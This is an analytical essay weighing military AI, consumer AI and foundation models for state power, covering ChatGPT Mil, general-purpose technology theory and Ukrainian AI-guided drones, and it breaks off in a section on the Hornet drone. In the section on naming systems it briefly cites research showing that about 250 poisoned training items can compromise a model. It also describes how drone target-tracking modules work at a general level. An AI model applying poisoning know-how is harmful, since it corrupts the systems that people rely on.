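# Military AI, consumer AI and foundation models: which matters most for strategy and security?

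## What do the three terms mean, and what makes a technology strategically important?

Security analysts disagree about whether military artificial intelligence (AI), consumer AI or foundation models matter most for the power and safety of states. *Military AI* is any AI system that armed forces use, whether its makers built it for war or adapted it from a civilian product. *Consumer AI* is AI in products for the general public, such as chatbots, recommendation feeds and phone cameras. A *foundation model* is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks; examples include the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Analysts disagree partly because these categories overlap.

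Armed forces used AI long before these terms were common. In the late 1980s the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, software for planning the transport of people and supplies. In the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group writes that AI became a strategic priority in 2017. That year the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to surveillance data, China published a national AI plan, and Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that made today's foundation models possible.

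### Two uses and one kind of system

A current example of military AI is the Kolibri 10 Advance, a Ukrainian attack drone that a pilot flies using the view from its camera. Once the drone has locked on to a target, its TFL-1 module can finish the attack even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link on the last stretch, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). ChatGPT is an obvious example of consumer AI. Its maker, OpenAI, said it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, as reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). ChatGPT runs on the GPT series, which are foundation models. They are also *large language models*, meaning foundation models trained mainly on text and now often on images, sound and code as well. The newest GPT models are also *frontier models*, meaning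 they are among the most capable of their time.

The second and third examples are the same thing under two descriptions. It gained a third, military AI, on August 31, 2026, when the Pentagon added a version called ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its internal platform for commercial AI tools. The platform had opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. In its press release, the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, promised staff "a familiar commercial experience" inside a secure environment. The work is mostly paperwork for personnel, logistics and contracting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, put the platform's users at 1.7 million out of a workforce of 3 million. A few weeks later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more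 than 2 million.

So one family of models is at once a foundation model, consumer AI and military AI. Nothing odd has happened. "Military" and "consumer" are names for uses, while "foundation model" is the name of a kind of system, and its proper opposite is the *specialised model*, which its makers build for one task or a few. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | The public uses it | Armed forces use it |
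|---|---|---|
| **Specialised model** | Image sharpening in a phone camera | Target tracking on an attack drone |
| **Foundation model** | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Mil |

Military AI is a category of use and foundation models are a type of technology, so asking which matters more is a little like asking whether army trucks matter more than diesel engines. An analyst can more sensibly compare specialised models with foundation models, whoever uses them, or military uses with civilian ones, whatever the model. The two comparisons can have different answers, since someone could think that AI matters most in war and also that the most important models in war will come from civilian laboratories.

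### How a foundation model differs from a specialised one

Developers train a foundation model in two stages, which Alan Hickey of OpenAI describes in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024). In *pre-training*, the model practises a task such as predicting the next word of a sentence, using vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better, and the model gradually learns general patterns. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Hickey gives the example of a model that can recognise objects in general after pre-training and, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, can identify the movements of an adversary's missiles.

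Fine-tuning needs far less data and money than pre-training. Most of the expense is therefore in pre-training, which all later uses share, and each additional use is cheap. Developers can also adapt a finished model without retraining it by connecting it to other software or building an application around it.

Developers train a specialised model for one task from the start. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm that learned to capture targets from more than 800,000 image frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculated that these frames would make less than ten hours of film, and doubted that this was enough for a weapon. The comparison with film is loose because, as they grant, the developers probably chose the frames carefully, but it does convey how the scale differs from a foundation model's. A specialised model needs much less *compute*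 (the computing power for training or running AI) than a foundation model and can run on board a weapon, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as summarising a contract.

Even experts confuse specialised models with foundation models. The Belfer Center's study group lists Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that propose targets, among the consequences of the transformer. But Lavender, as journalists have reconstructed it from interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, computes a risk score for each person from data such as phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address. A specialised model can do that, and nothing described in those accounts requires a foundation model. People who cite Lavender to show how much foundation models matter may well be misclassifying it.

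Some products combine these categories. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, uses specialised vision models to find vehicles in images and a language interface that lets users ask questions in plain English. Claude became part of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system in a similar way. For such products, it helps to ask which component performs the task that matters.

### The case for naming the system

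Wood and colleagues, most of them at the Hamburg University of Technology, want writers to avoid the word "AI" wherever they can. They survey what armed forces use, from systems that advise commanders and weapons that pick their own targets to maintenance software, aerial refuelling and office chatbots. These systems fail in different ways. Face recognition of the kind Clearview AI offered to Ukraine may produce false matches, with a bias against some ethnic groups. Software that transcribes and translates intercepted Russian speech may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A program that schedules repairs by learning from past breakdowns may have the least data on the worst ones, because those destroyed the aircraft and its records.

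A criticism of one system therefore does not necessarily apply to another, and a rule written for "military AI" will fit some of these systems badly. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should say "large language model" or "computer vision system" and state what the system is for. Stating the purpose matters as much as naming the technology. Wood and colleagues have few worries about GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that uses a language model mainly to find the right policy document among thousands. They have many worries about office assistants that use the same kind of model to write text, because a model that produces plausible wording can replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning.

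The argument is convincing about risks, its intended subject, but less so about strategic importance. A fault usually lies in a particular system, but power may come from many modest uses of one underlying model, and a system-by-system inventory misses their combined effect. Wood and colleagues partly concede this when they quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Inspecting lamps and motors one at a time would not have shown how important electricity was. Some faults are also shared by many systems. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data were enough to compromise a model, and a flaw of that kind in a foundation model reaches every office and headquarters that adopts it.

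### Why civilian and military uses become harder to tell apart

Hickey asks how the same versatility affects relations between states. His central concept, taken from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, is *distinguishability*, or how easily other states can tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones. States infer each other's intentions partly from what they build, and a narrow system makes this easier. Hickey's example is the American Aegis missile defence system, which can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would fare poorly against longer-range ones. He writes that Vladimir Putin supported an Aegis deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles and was plainly meant to stop Iran's.

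A foundation model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports, and one that plans a company's deliveries can also plan an army's. Converting a model from civilian to military use is cheap and may be quick, so a rival who sees a state building or adopting these models cannot easily tell what they are for. The rival may then assume the worst and respond to a threat that does not exist, or it may overlook a real threat.

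The distinction is harder to draw for some components of AI than for others. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, somewhat better for compute, medium for software and high for hardware, since a missile launcher is recognisable whatever code it runs. Drones are also a partial exception. In 2024 their makers used different models from those of the frontier companies, because drones have to navigate in space, cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre, and have little room for computing on board. Hickey also allows that foundation models could help detect military activity by sifting satellite and sensor data, and he leaves open whether this will outweigh their effect of making the distinction harder.

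ChatGPT Mil gives a rough measurement of conversion time. OpenAI announced the project on February 9, 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Work on the version for sensitive but unclassified information began that month, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It took until the end of August, a little under seven months after the announcement. That is fast for military procurement, but the project only adapted a civilian office assistant for military office work. Putting a model into a weapon or a command post would require much more demanding testing. The Pentagon also announced the conversion in a press release, so foreign governments didn't have to guess whether it had happened. The problem Hickey describes will arise when a state has reasons to keep a conversion secret.

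### Criteria of strategic importance

A technology is strategically important to the extent that having or lacking it changes what a state can achieve when others resist. This definition is too vague to settle an argument, but it breaks down into six criteria: the size of the effect on the balance of power, the breadth of uses, speed, the scarcity of the inputs, how long a lead lasts, and what would have happened without the technology.

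The size of a technology's strategic effect is how much it shifts the balance between rivals, not how much it changes in absolute terms. If both sides in a war fit their drones with modules that defeat jamming, the fighting may change a great deal while neither side gains an advantage. Hickey points out that effects can be direct or indirect. A foundation model may directly improve weapons and the staff work behind them. It may also raise productivity, trade and scientific output, which a state can later use to build power of every kind.

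Foundation models do best on the criterion of breadth. Hickey cites an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that applications built on them could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. Theories of general-purpose technology emphasize breadth, but it doesn't make up for a small effect, and a technology with only one use, such as nuclear warheads, can still be strategically important.

A technology's speed is better judged by when it has an effect than by when it is delivered. The drone module has its effect on the day of the attack. Two million people can have access to a chatbot long before their organisation plans or fights any better, and the number of users does not show when that improvement happens.

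A state may control a scarce input to a technology and still lose its lead quickly. Few organisations can build a frontier model, because doing so takes skilled people and enormous compute, and the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that in 2024 only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, could make. But the finished model's parameters fit into fairly small files, which a thief can copy and which anyone can download if the model is *open-weight*. States that cannot build a model can also rent one, as the Belfer Center's study group notes of smaller countries that license commercial models, but they then depend on the supplier's terms. The Pentagon ran into this problem when it planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the plan collapsed because Anthropic, Claude's maker, insisted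 on contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

Analysts probably neglect the last criterion most. A new technology should be compared with the next best alternative, which is seldom nothing at all. Anti-radar missiles could select their own targets decades before the present wave of AI, so a new missile that does so with a neural network deserves credit only for the improvement. The same comparison can show that a class of technology matters more than a particular product. When ChatGPT Mil arrived on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, Gemini had been there for almost nine months, and one defence official told Nextgov that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. The Pentagon would have lost rather little without OpenAI's product, but GenAI.mil would not have existed without foundation models.

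### Now, later, and within reach

People who agree on all six criteria can still misunderstand each other, because "what matters most?" can mean at least three different questions. One is what matters most now. A Ukrainian commander who needs drones that can get through jamming this month is asking that question, and battlefield evidence can answer it. Another is what will matter most later, perhaps over the ten or twenty years for which a defence ministry plans its forces. Answering that requires forecasts of how fast models will improve and how well institutions will absorb them, so any answer is highly uncertain. A specialised drone module could easily matter most now and a foundation model later, without any contradiction.

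The remaining question is what policy can still influence, and the answer can reverse the ranking that the other two questions produce. The broad principles behind foundation models are public knowledge, so a government can do little about who has them, however important they are. It can do more about the chips, the machines that make them and the terms on which its own forces buy models. Hickey's recommendations follow this logic. He regards foundation models as the source of the problem, but he thinks limits on particular weapons platforms are more workable than limits on the models. His reason is that developers are training increasingly general systems, while inspectors can still count launchers.

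## Why might a general-purpose technology matter more than a weapon?

The argument for ranking foundation models above any weapon rests mainly on their breadth. Long before these models existed, economists developed a theory of what breadth does by studying steam power, electricity and computers. They define a *general-purpose technology* by three features. It keeps improving for a long time because a whole field of research grows up around it. It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it for many purposes. It also has strong complementarities, meaning that its full benefits arrive only after people have changed other technologies to fit it. Factories, for example, gained most from electric power once engineers had improved machine tools so that each machine could run on its own motor.

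A technology needs all three features to count as general-purpose. Aircraft engines improved steadily and combined well with other inventions, but their range of uses is too limited to make them pervasive. Many technologies are *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military applications, without being general-purpose.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, extended the theory from economies to armed forces in *Engines of power* (2023). They treat the branches of a military as economists treat the sectors of an economy, and they argue that a general-purpose technology affects military power broadly, indirectly and after a delay. They draw mainly on the history of electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War.

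### How electricity changed armed forces

People at the time expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world, and in 1911 an American magazine imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and guns would be as obsolete as bows. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electric firing of guns. On the dreadnought, the battleship that many historians consider the key naval innovation of the period, electrical communications and range finders let officers direct the heavy guns centrally and hit targets at long range. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German U-boats, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's secret offer of an alliance to Mexico.

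Ding and Dafoe expect AI to have larger effects in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, where many modest improvements add up, than in autonomous weapons. They think people who concentrate on autonomous weapons are repeating the mistake someone would have made in 1890 by looking for the important electrical weapon.

A general-purpose technology such as electricity affects military power indirectly, through industry. Electric motors on individual machines made standardised mass production possible, and by the First World War an army's strength depended heavily on how many standard weapons civilian firms could make. The US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres to keep war production going. In the Second World War, American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

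This is the weakest part of the case. American aircraft production also depended heavily on the size of the economy and its distance from enemy bombers. Ding and Dafoe quote a 46% rise in American energy use between 1939 and 1944, but that figure covers fuels as well as electricity. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, tested the productivity claim on manufacturing data from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost from the spread of electric power, and gains that varied widely between countries and industries. Ding and Dafoe could answer that they expect variation, since some countries adopt a technology better than others. But if the gains vary that much, a planner can infer little about their size from the fact that a technology is general-purpose.

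There is better evidence that general-purpose technologies take decades to spread. American factories did not widely adopt electricity until the 1920s, about four decades after the light bulb. Ding and Dafoe traced when militaries first introduced specific electrical innovations, first used them in war and finally made them standard. Even the early adopters made them standard only just before the First World War, and later adopters did so between the wars or after 1945. Radar, perhaps the most important military application of electricity, arrived in the 1940s, although the physicist Heinrich Hertz had discovered the principle behind it in 1888.

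People and organisations caused much of this delay. Around 1910 an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, so the army struggled to keep its electricians. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their ships. The army ran its coastal forts on direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. It eventually adopted the civilian standard because a separate system had become too expensive to maintain.

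A general-purpose technology can have some military effects early. Russian forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, decades before electricity had spread through every branch of any military. Ding and Dafoe's claim about a long delay concerns the largest effects, which depend on many uses working together.

### Why compare electricity with the submarine?

Ding and Dafoe compared electricity with the submarine to show that electricity's generality mattered, rather than some other feature of the period or the militaries involved. Both technologies entered military use in the same era and disrupted established ways of fighting. But the submarine had very few civilian uses and one main military use, as a platform for weapons. Its military impact also came quickly. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies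 had substantial fleets. If a country adopted submarines successfully but struggled with electricity, its military culture or general poverty would be a poor explanation, because either should have held back both.

Russia fits that description. Its military tried hard to electrify by sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising domestic firms. Its electric mines were good enough to damage two British ships in the Crimean War and to attract a Japanese delegation in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it imported components such as high-voltage transformers. When war cut off the imports, Russian industry could not replace them. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

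The consequences were severe at Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the knowledge to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could learn their marching orders. Britain, by contrast, drew on civilian engineers to fight the war with effective wireless communications and electric fire control. Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription at a tribunal in Middlesex. Among those who argued that their civilian work served the country better, electrical workers were far more common than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines.

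Russia's submarines came much closer to matching Britain's. The Russian navy had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer, the *Krab*. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in total, and Russia's Bars class sank eight in 1916–17. Russia's shipbuilding industry was weak too, but a submarine force needs only a small group of skilled people, which Russia had.

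The comparison rules out the simplest rival explanation, that Russian forces were bad at adopting anything new, but it can't show much more. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of relying on a single general-purpose technology. The submarine is also an imperfect control. Russian submarines depended on German engines, so a weak industrial base hurt them as well.

A bigger problem with this comparison is that electricity and submarines differ in scale as well as generality. A few hundred trained people can operate 18 submarines, whereas wiring an army takes thousands of electricians and the factories to supply them. Any technology that an army needs in huge quantities might have exposed the same weakness. Russia ran badly short of artillery shells in 1915, for example, and shells are not a general-purpose technology. Comparing electricity with a narrow but mass-produced technology would be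 a harder test of the theory.

### Inventing first or spreading furthest

The argument about armed forces is part of a wider theory of how great powers rise, which Ding set out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks that *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into wide and effective use, matters more than inventing it. On his account, the country that gains most is the one that puts a general-purpose technology to work throughout its economy. He is arguing against *leading-sector theory*, according to which a state becomes dominant by pioneering new technologies and holding a near-monopoly in a few fast-growing industries.

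The theories also disagree about timing and policy. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that leading-sector theorists expect a technology to have its greatest impact soon after its invention, and recommend basic research and support for exceptional talent. Ding expects the impact to build over decades and recommends what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, courses and technical associations that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

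Ding's most useful case is Japan. In the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and excelled in semiconductors and computer hardware. By leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. Ding argues that American organisations adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers and computer scientists, and that this led to a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

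Japan's case counts against leading-sector theory, but it does not prove that diffusion theory should replace it. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews with a reply from Ding, offers other explanations. One reviewer, David Kang, argues that Japan had far too few people to match the American economy, and that its leaders then declined to make the reforms it needed. Ding replies that Japan was a serious contender. In the early 1990s, its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%, compared with around 65% for China's total output today. These figures answer Kang's point about population fairly well, but not his point about reform.

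Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. If analysts can recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed an economy, advising them to favour such technologies doesn't help. Ding points to the economist Sergio Petralia's method of counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. This can show early on how pervasive a technology is, but it is much less useful for judging whether the complementary changes will follow.

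Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related problem of circularity, which is that Ding tends to identify good institutions by the successful diffusion that followed them. Ding concedes that he does not specify in advance which arrangements work, but he answers that the institutions' function has stayed the same, from night lectures for mechanics in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third. That is a reasonable historical account, but a government deciding what to fund needs something more specific.

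Drezner also thinks the theory says too little about politics, because diffusion creates losers who may resist it and few politicians will invest in a benefit that arrives decades later. Ding agrees that the politics deserves more study. He adds that leaders can at least use the theory to identify what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's pool of AI engineers.

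### Do general-purpose technologies narrow military gaps?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, also likens AI to electricity, but he thinks it might help weaker militaries catch up. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) starts from his *adoption-capacity theory*, in which the financial and organisational requirements of a military innovation determine how fast it spreads and who gains from it. The financial requirements depend on what each unit costs and whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational requirements depend on how far the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the status of its most powerful members.

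Expensive technologies favour rich states, but technologies that demand major organisational change can hurt leading militaries, which have the most invested in their existing way of fighting. The aircraft carrier illustrates both effects. Only wealthy countries could afford carriers, but the Royal Navy, which invented them in 1918, was so committed to battleships that it valued carriers mainly for launching spotter planes. The United States and Japan saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield, and they overtook Britain.

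Horowitz, who studied only narrow AI, argued that commercial demand spreads a technology quickly. Railways had military value in the 19th century, but companies profited from shipping goods and built dense networks in many countries, so no state could keep a lead in railways for long. AI companies likewise publish research and release software, and a finished algorithm is easy to copy. If military AI remains similar to commercial AI, he wrote, it could narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other states.

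He also described the opposite outcome, in which the leaders pull further ahead. This could happen if the most valuable military systems, such as an algorithm that coordinates a battle at machine speed, have no civilian counterpart. It could also happen if training compute becomes so expensive that only the richest states and companies can afford it.

Ding and Dafoe reply that a technology can be on sale everywhere and still benefit mainly those who have the engineers, suppliers and infrastructure to use it. Buying a dynamo, for example, does not give an army the means to electrify. When the strongest militaries also have the strongest civilian base, a general-purpose technology will therefore reinforce their lead. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) gives this some support from civilian life, where AI adoption is higher in places that already have electricity, internet access and digital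 skills.

Both sides think that using a technology matters more than having access to it. Horowitz points out that every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to project power rapidly. They disagree about the main obstacle. Horowitz sees it in the military, where habit and rank often hold back the leader, while Ding and Dafoe see it in the civilian economy, where the leader often has an advantage.

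Both could be right about the same country. The United States has an outstanding AI industry, but its navy passed over an advanced armed drone and spent the money on one that refuels crewed aircraft. Ding and Dafoe also don't predict that established powers always win, because by their logic a challenger with the stronger civilian base would gain ground.

Foundation models make the comparison with 1914 less exact. A state that rents a foreign model is exposed in roughly the way Russia was when its imported electrical transformers stopped arriving. But no supplier can take back an open-weight model. The state will still need chips to run it and people who can adapt it, but open-weight models give weaker states a somewhat better chance than Russia had with electricity.

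### Does AI follow electricity's timetable?

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s, when there were breakthroughs in *deep learning*, the training of many-layered neural networks. They write that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s.

They treat AI as a single technology, but deep learning produced both foundation models and the specialised models that guide drones. One could compare deep learning to electricity, and drone guidance and chatbots to appliances that run on it. On this view, the theory suggests that AI as a whole matters more than any single weapon, but it does not rank one kind of model above the other. Foundation models have a stronger claim to be general-purpose in their own right, since a single model has so many uses, but that claim depends on what people manage to do with them.

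AI tools have spread quickly. More than 1.2 billion people used them within three years, according to a Microsoft estimate in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). People can use chatbots on phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity needed wires to every building. In the United States, generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach similar levels of use at work, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports national surveys.

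The same surveys show that much of this use is light. In August 2026, 60.8% of American adults under 65 used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, but its use took up only 5.3% of total working hours and saved 2.1%. Even if workers used all the saved time to produce more, output would rise by about 2%, a welcome gain but not one on the scale of an industrial revolution. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls American adoption "widespread but shallow". People use the tools in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use them.

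However, people are using AI more often. Edelman (2026) reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Growth this fast could make the August figures outdated within a year. But according to the theory, the large gains come from changing how offices work, and a person can use a chatbot every day without that happening.

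International figures give another reason not to equate widespread use with effective adoption. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. This fits Ding's point that the leading inventor need not be the leading user. But the share of users is not a measure of power, because by that standard the Emirates would be the world's foremost AI power.

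Even the count of users is uncertain. Microsoft's figure for the United States is about half of Harvard's, and the two measure different things. Microsoft counts users of selected AI websites and apps. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that this leaves out AI features inside other software, and that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, countries that matter a great deal to security analysts. The historian Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, had asked who decides what counts as successful uptake, and by what measure, which nobody has yet settled for AI.

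The delay that Ding and Dafoe predict includes both the time a technology takes to reach its users and the time organisations take to retrain people, redesign their work and overcome resistance. AI has nearly eliminated the first part, but officers still have reasons to protect their authority, however quickly the software reaches them. This second part may shrink too. Ding and Dafoe note some evidence that the wait for productivity gains has shortened from one general-purpose technology to the next. Wei and Solingen also raise the possibility that AI could help with its own adoption. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory, a foundation model can write some of the software that an organisation needs to use it.

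The date in the 2050s deserves little weight. It rests on one precedent, and the length of that delay depends on the starting point. It took about four decades from the light bulb to the 1920s, but more than five from the dynamo of 1866. A 40-year delay counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in the 2060s, while a 20-year delay counted from the early 2010s would end in the early 2030s. A defence ministry that plans ten or twenty years ahead would have to prepare very differently for those two dates.

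As with the dynamo in factories, a good test of AI in armed forces is whether it improves or changes how they work. GenAI.mil's user numbers show only that the Pentagon has acquired the technology and that its staff want it. Effective adoption would mean that headquarters plan faster or better, that units need fewer people for the same work, or that commanders have changed procedures that made sense only without AI.

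## What has specialised military AI changed in war?

Drones have changed how armies fight in Ukraine far more visibly than chatbots have changed how the Pentagon works. The French research institute Ifri estimates in *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026) that drones caused under 10% of frontline casualties in 2022 and over 70% by 2025. Soldiers near the front now move in groups of two or three because larger groups are more likely to be attacked. But until 2025 very few of these drones carried any AI, so much of the change came from cheap airframes and human pilots. The effect of AI guidance is harder to measure.

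### How a drone holds its target without a pilot

The Kolibri, the attack drone with the TFL-1 module, is a *first-person-view* (FPV) drone, the most common kind of Ukrainian-built attack drone. Its pilot controls it by radio, and Russian units jam the signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Portable jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable vehicles and guns, so the pilot of an ordinary drone often loses control in the last few seconds of an attack.

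*Terminal guidance* software takes over for those seconds. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes a module from The Fourth Law, the company behind the TFL-1. The pilot finds a truck in the picture and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm finds the truck again in each new frame, while another works the flight controls to keep the drone heading towards it. A neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as it turns and grows larger. The camera, computer and motors are all on the drone, so if the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's radius, the drone can keep heading towards the truck without a radio link.

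With that module, the pilot picks the target. Other modules can also find targets themselves, through *automatic target recognition*. Their software detects an object, classifies it as, say, a tank or a minivan, and tracks it. Developers train the software on labelled images until it associates patterns of pixels with each category. A Ukrainian module called ZIR can recognise infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, and lock on from a kilometre away.

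These tasks need little compute because they are narrow. The model only has to locate the truck in the picture, which takes no language or general knowledge. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), another Washington think tank, also finds that specific, predictable tasks such as terminal guidance need little processing power or memory. A fast response matters more. The VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. A drone chasing one at that speed covers 22 metres a second, or about 75 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second. If a large model took a second to respond, the drone would be steering by an image taken 22 metres earlier.

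*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models. It also reports that these models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin chips, which are roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the company's H200 data-centre chip. The size comparison is loose, since some language models have well under a billion parameters. The chip comparison understates the gap, because developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips. Some drones use even less powerful hardware than an Orin. The Fourth Law's whole module, including the camera, costs $50 to $100.

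Small models can also be more accurate. CSIS reported in early 2025 that a team at Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, analysed drone video much better than a single comprehensive one. Newer foundation models might do better in that comparison, though not if they had to run on a $50 board.

### How much does guidance add?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%, so units can use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules, and not from controlled trials. They are also not fully consistent. CSIS calls the improvement three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of about 20% but not 10%, and it reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50%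 of the time without AI, well above that baseline. A strike may also count as successful if it hits a tank somewhere other than its weakest point, which can disable the tank without destroying it.

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) recorded results from six months as a volunteer on a drone team without AI guidance. The drone hit its target and exploded in 43% of sorties, and enemy jamming brought it down in 31%. If guidance had turned every jammed sortie into a hit, the success rate would have been 74%, which is within the range CSIS reports for AI but less than double the team's actual rate. Even 74% is an upper limit, because some of the jammed drones would have missed anyway and others were probably jammed before the pilot could see a target.

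Guidance therefore helps novice pilots much more than experienced ones, which may be its most important effect for an army short of people. A basic Ukrainian course for FPV pilots takes about five weeks, whereas CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

Few drones had such features at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones, so about one in 200 had AI. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing drones. The overall drone supply was also growing quickly. Ukraine's forces received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda (*Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, 2025). In the first half of 2026, the country signed drone contracts worth about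 $8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press (*Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year*, 2026).

A rough calculation suggests that AI was not yet driving the results in 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits by FPV and bomber drones that year, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). Even if FPV drones made all of them, that would be 27 hits for every 100 FPV drones supplied. Some drones were still in storage and some hits probably went unfilmed, but the total should have been far higher if most of the fleet had been hitting 70–80% of its targets.

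Ukraine and Russia can also avoid jamming without AI by using fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin cable behind them and send signals through it instead of by radio. By April 2026 Ukraine had delivered 92% as many of these drones as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In an article for CEPA, a US policy institute, the journalist David Kirichenko wrote that fibre-optic drones still dominated the battlefield while units waited for AI targeting to improve. The cable can snag, adds weight and makes it hard for the drone to double back, so AI guidance has advantages over it, though smaller ones than over an unprotected radio link.

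### The Hornet campaign of 2026

AI more plausibly deserves credit at ranges where a cable is impractical. The Hornet, an American-made drone, costs $5,000 and can carry a 5 kg warhead up to 200 kilometres, according to the Kyiv Independent. The operator places a cursor over a vehicle and confirms the attack. The drone then guides itself to the target, even if the driver swerves.

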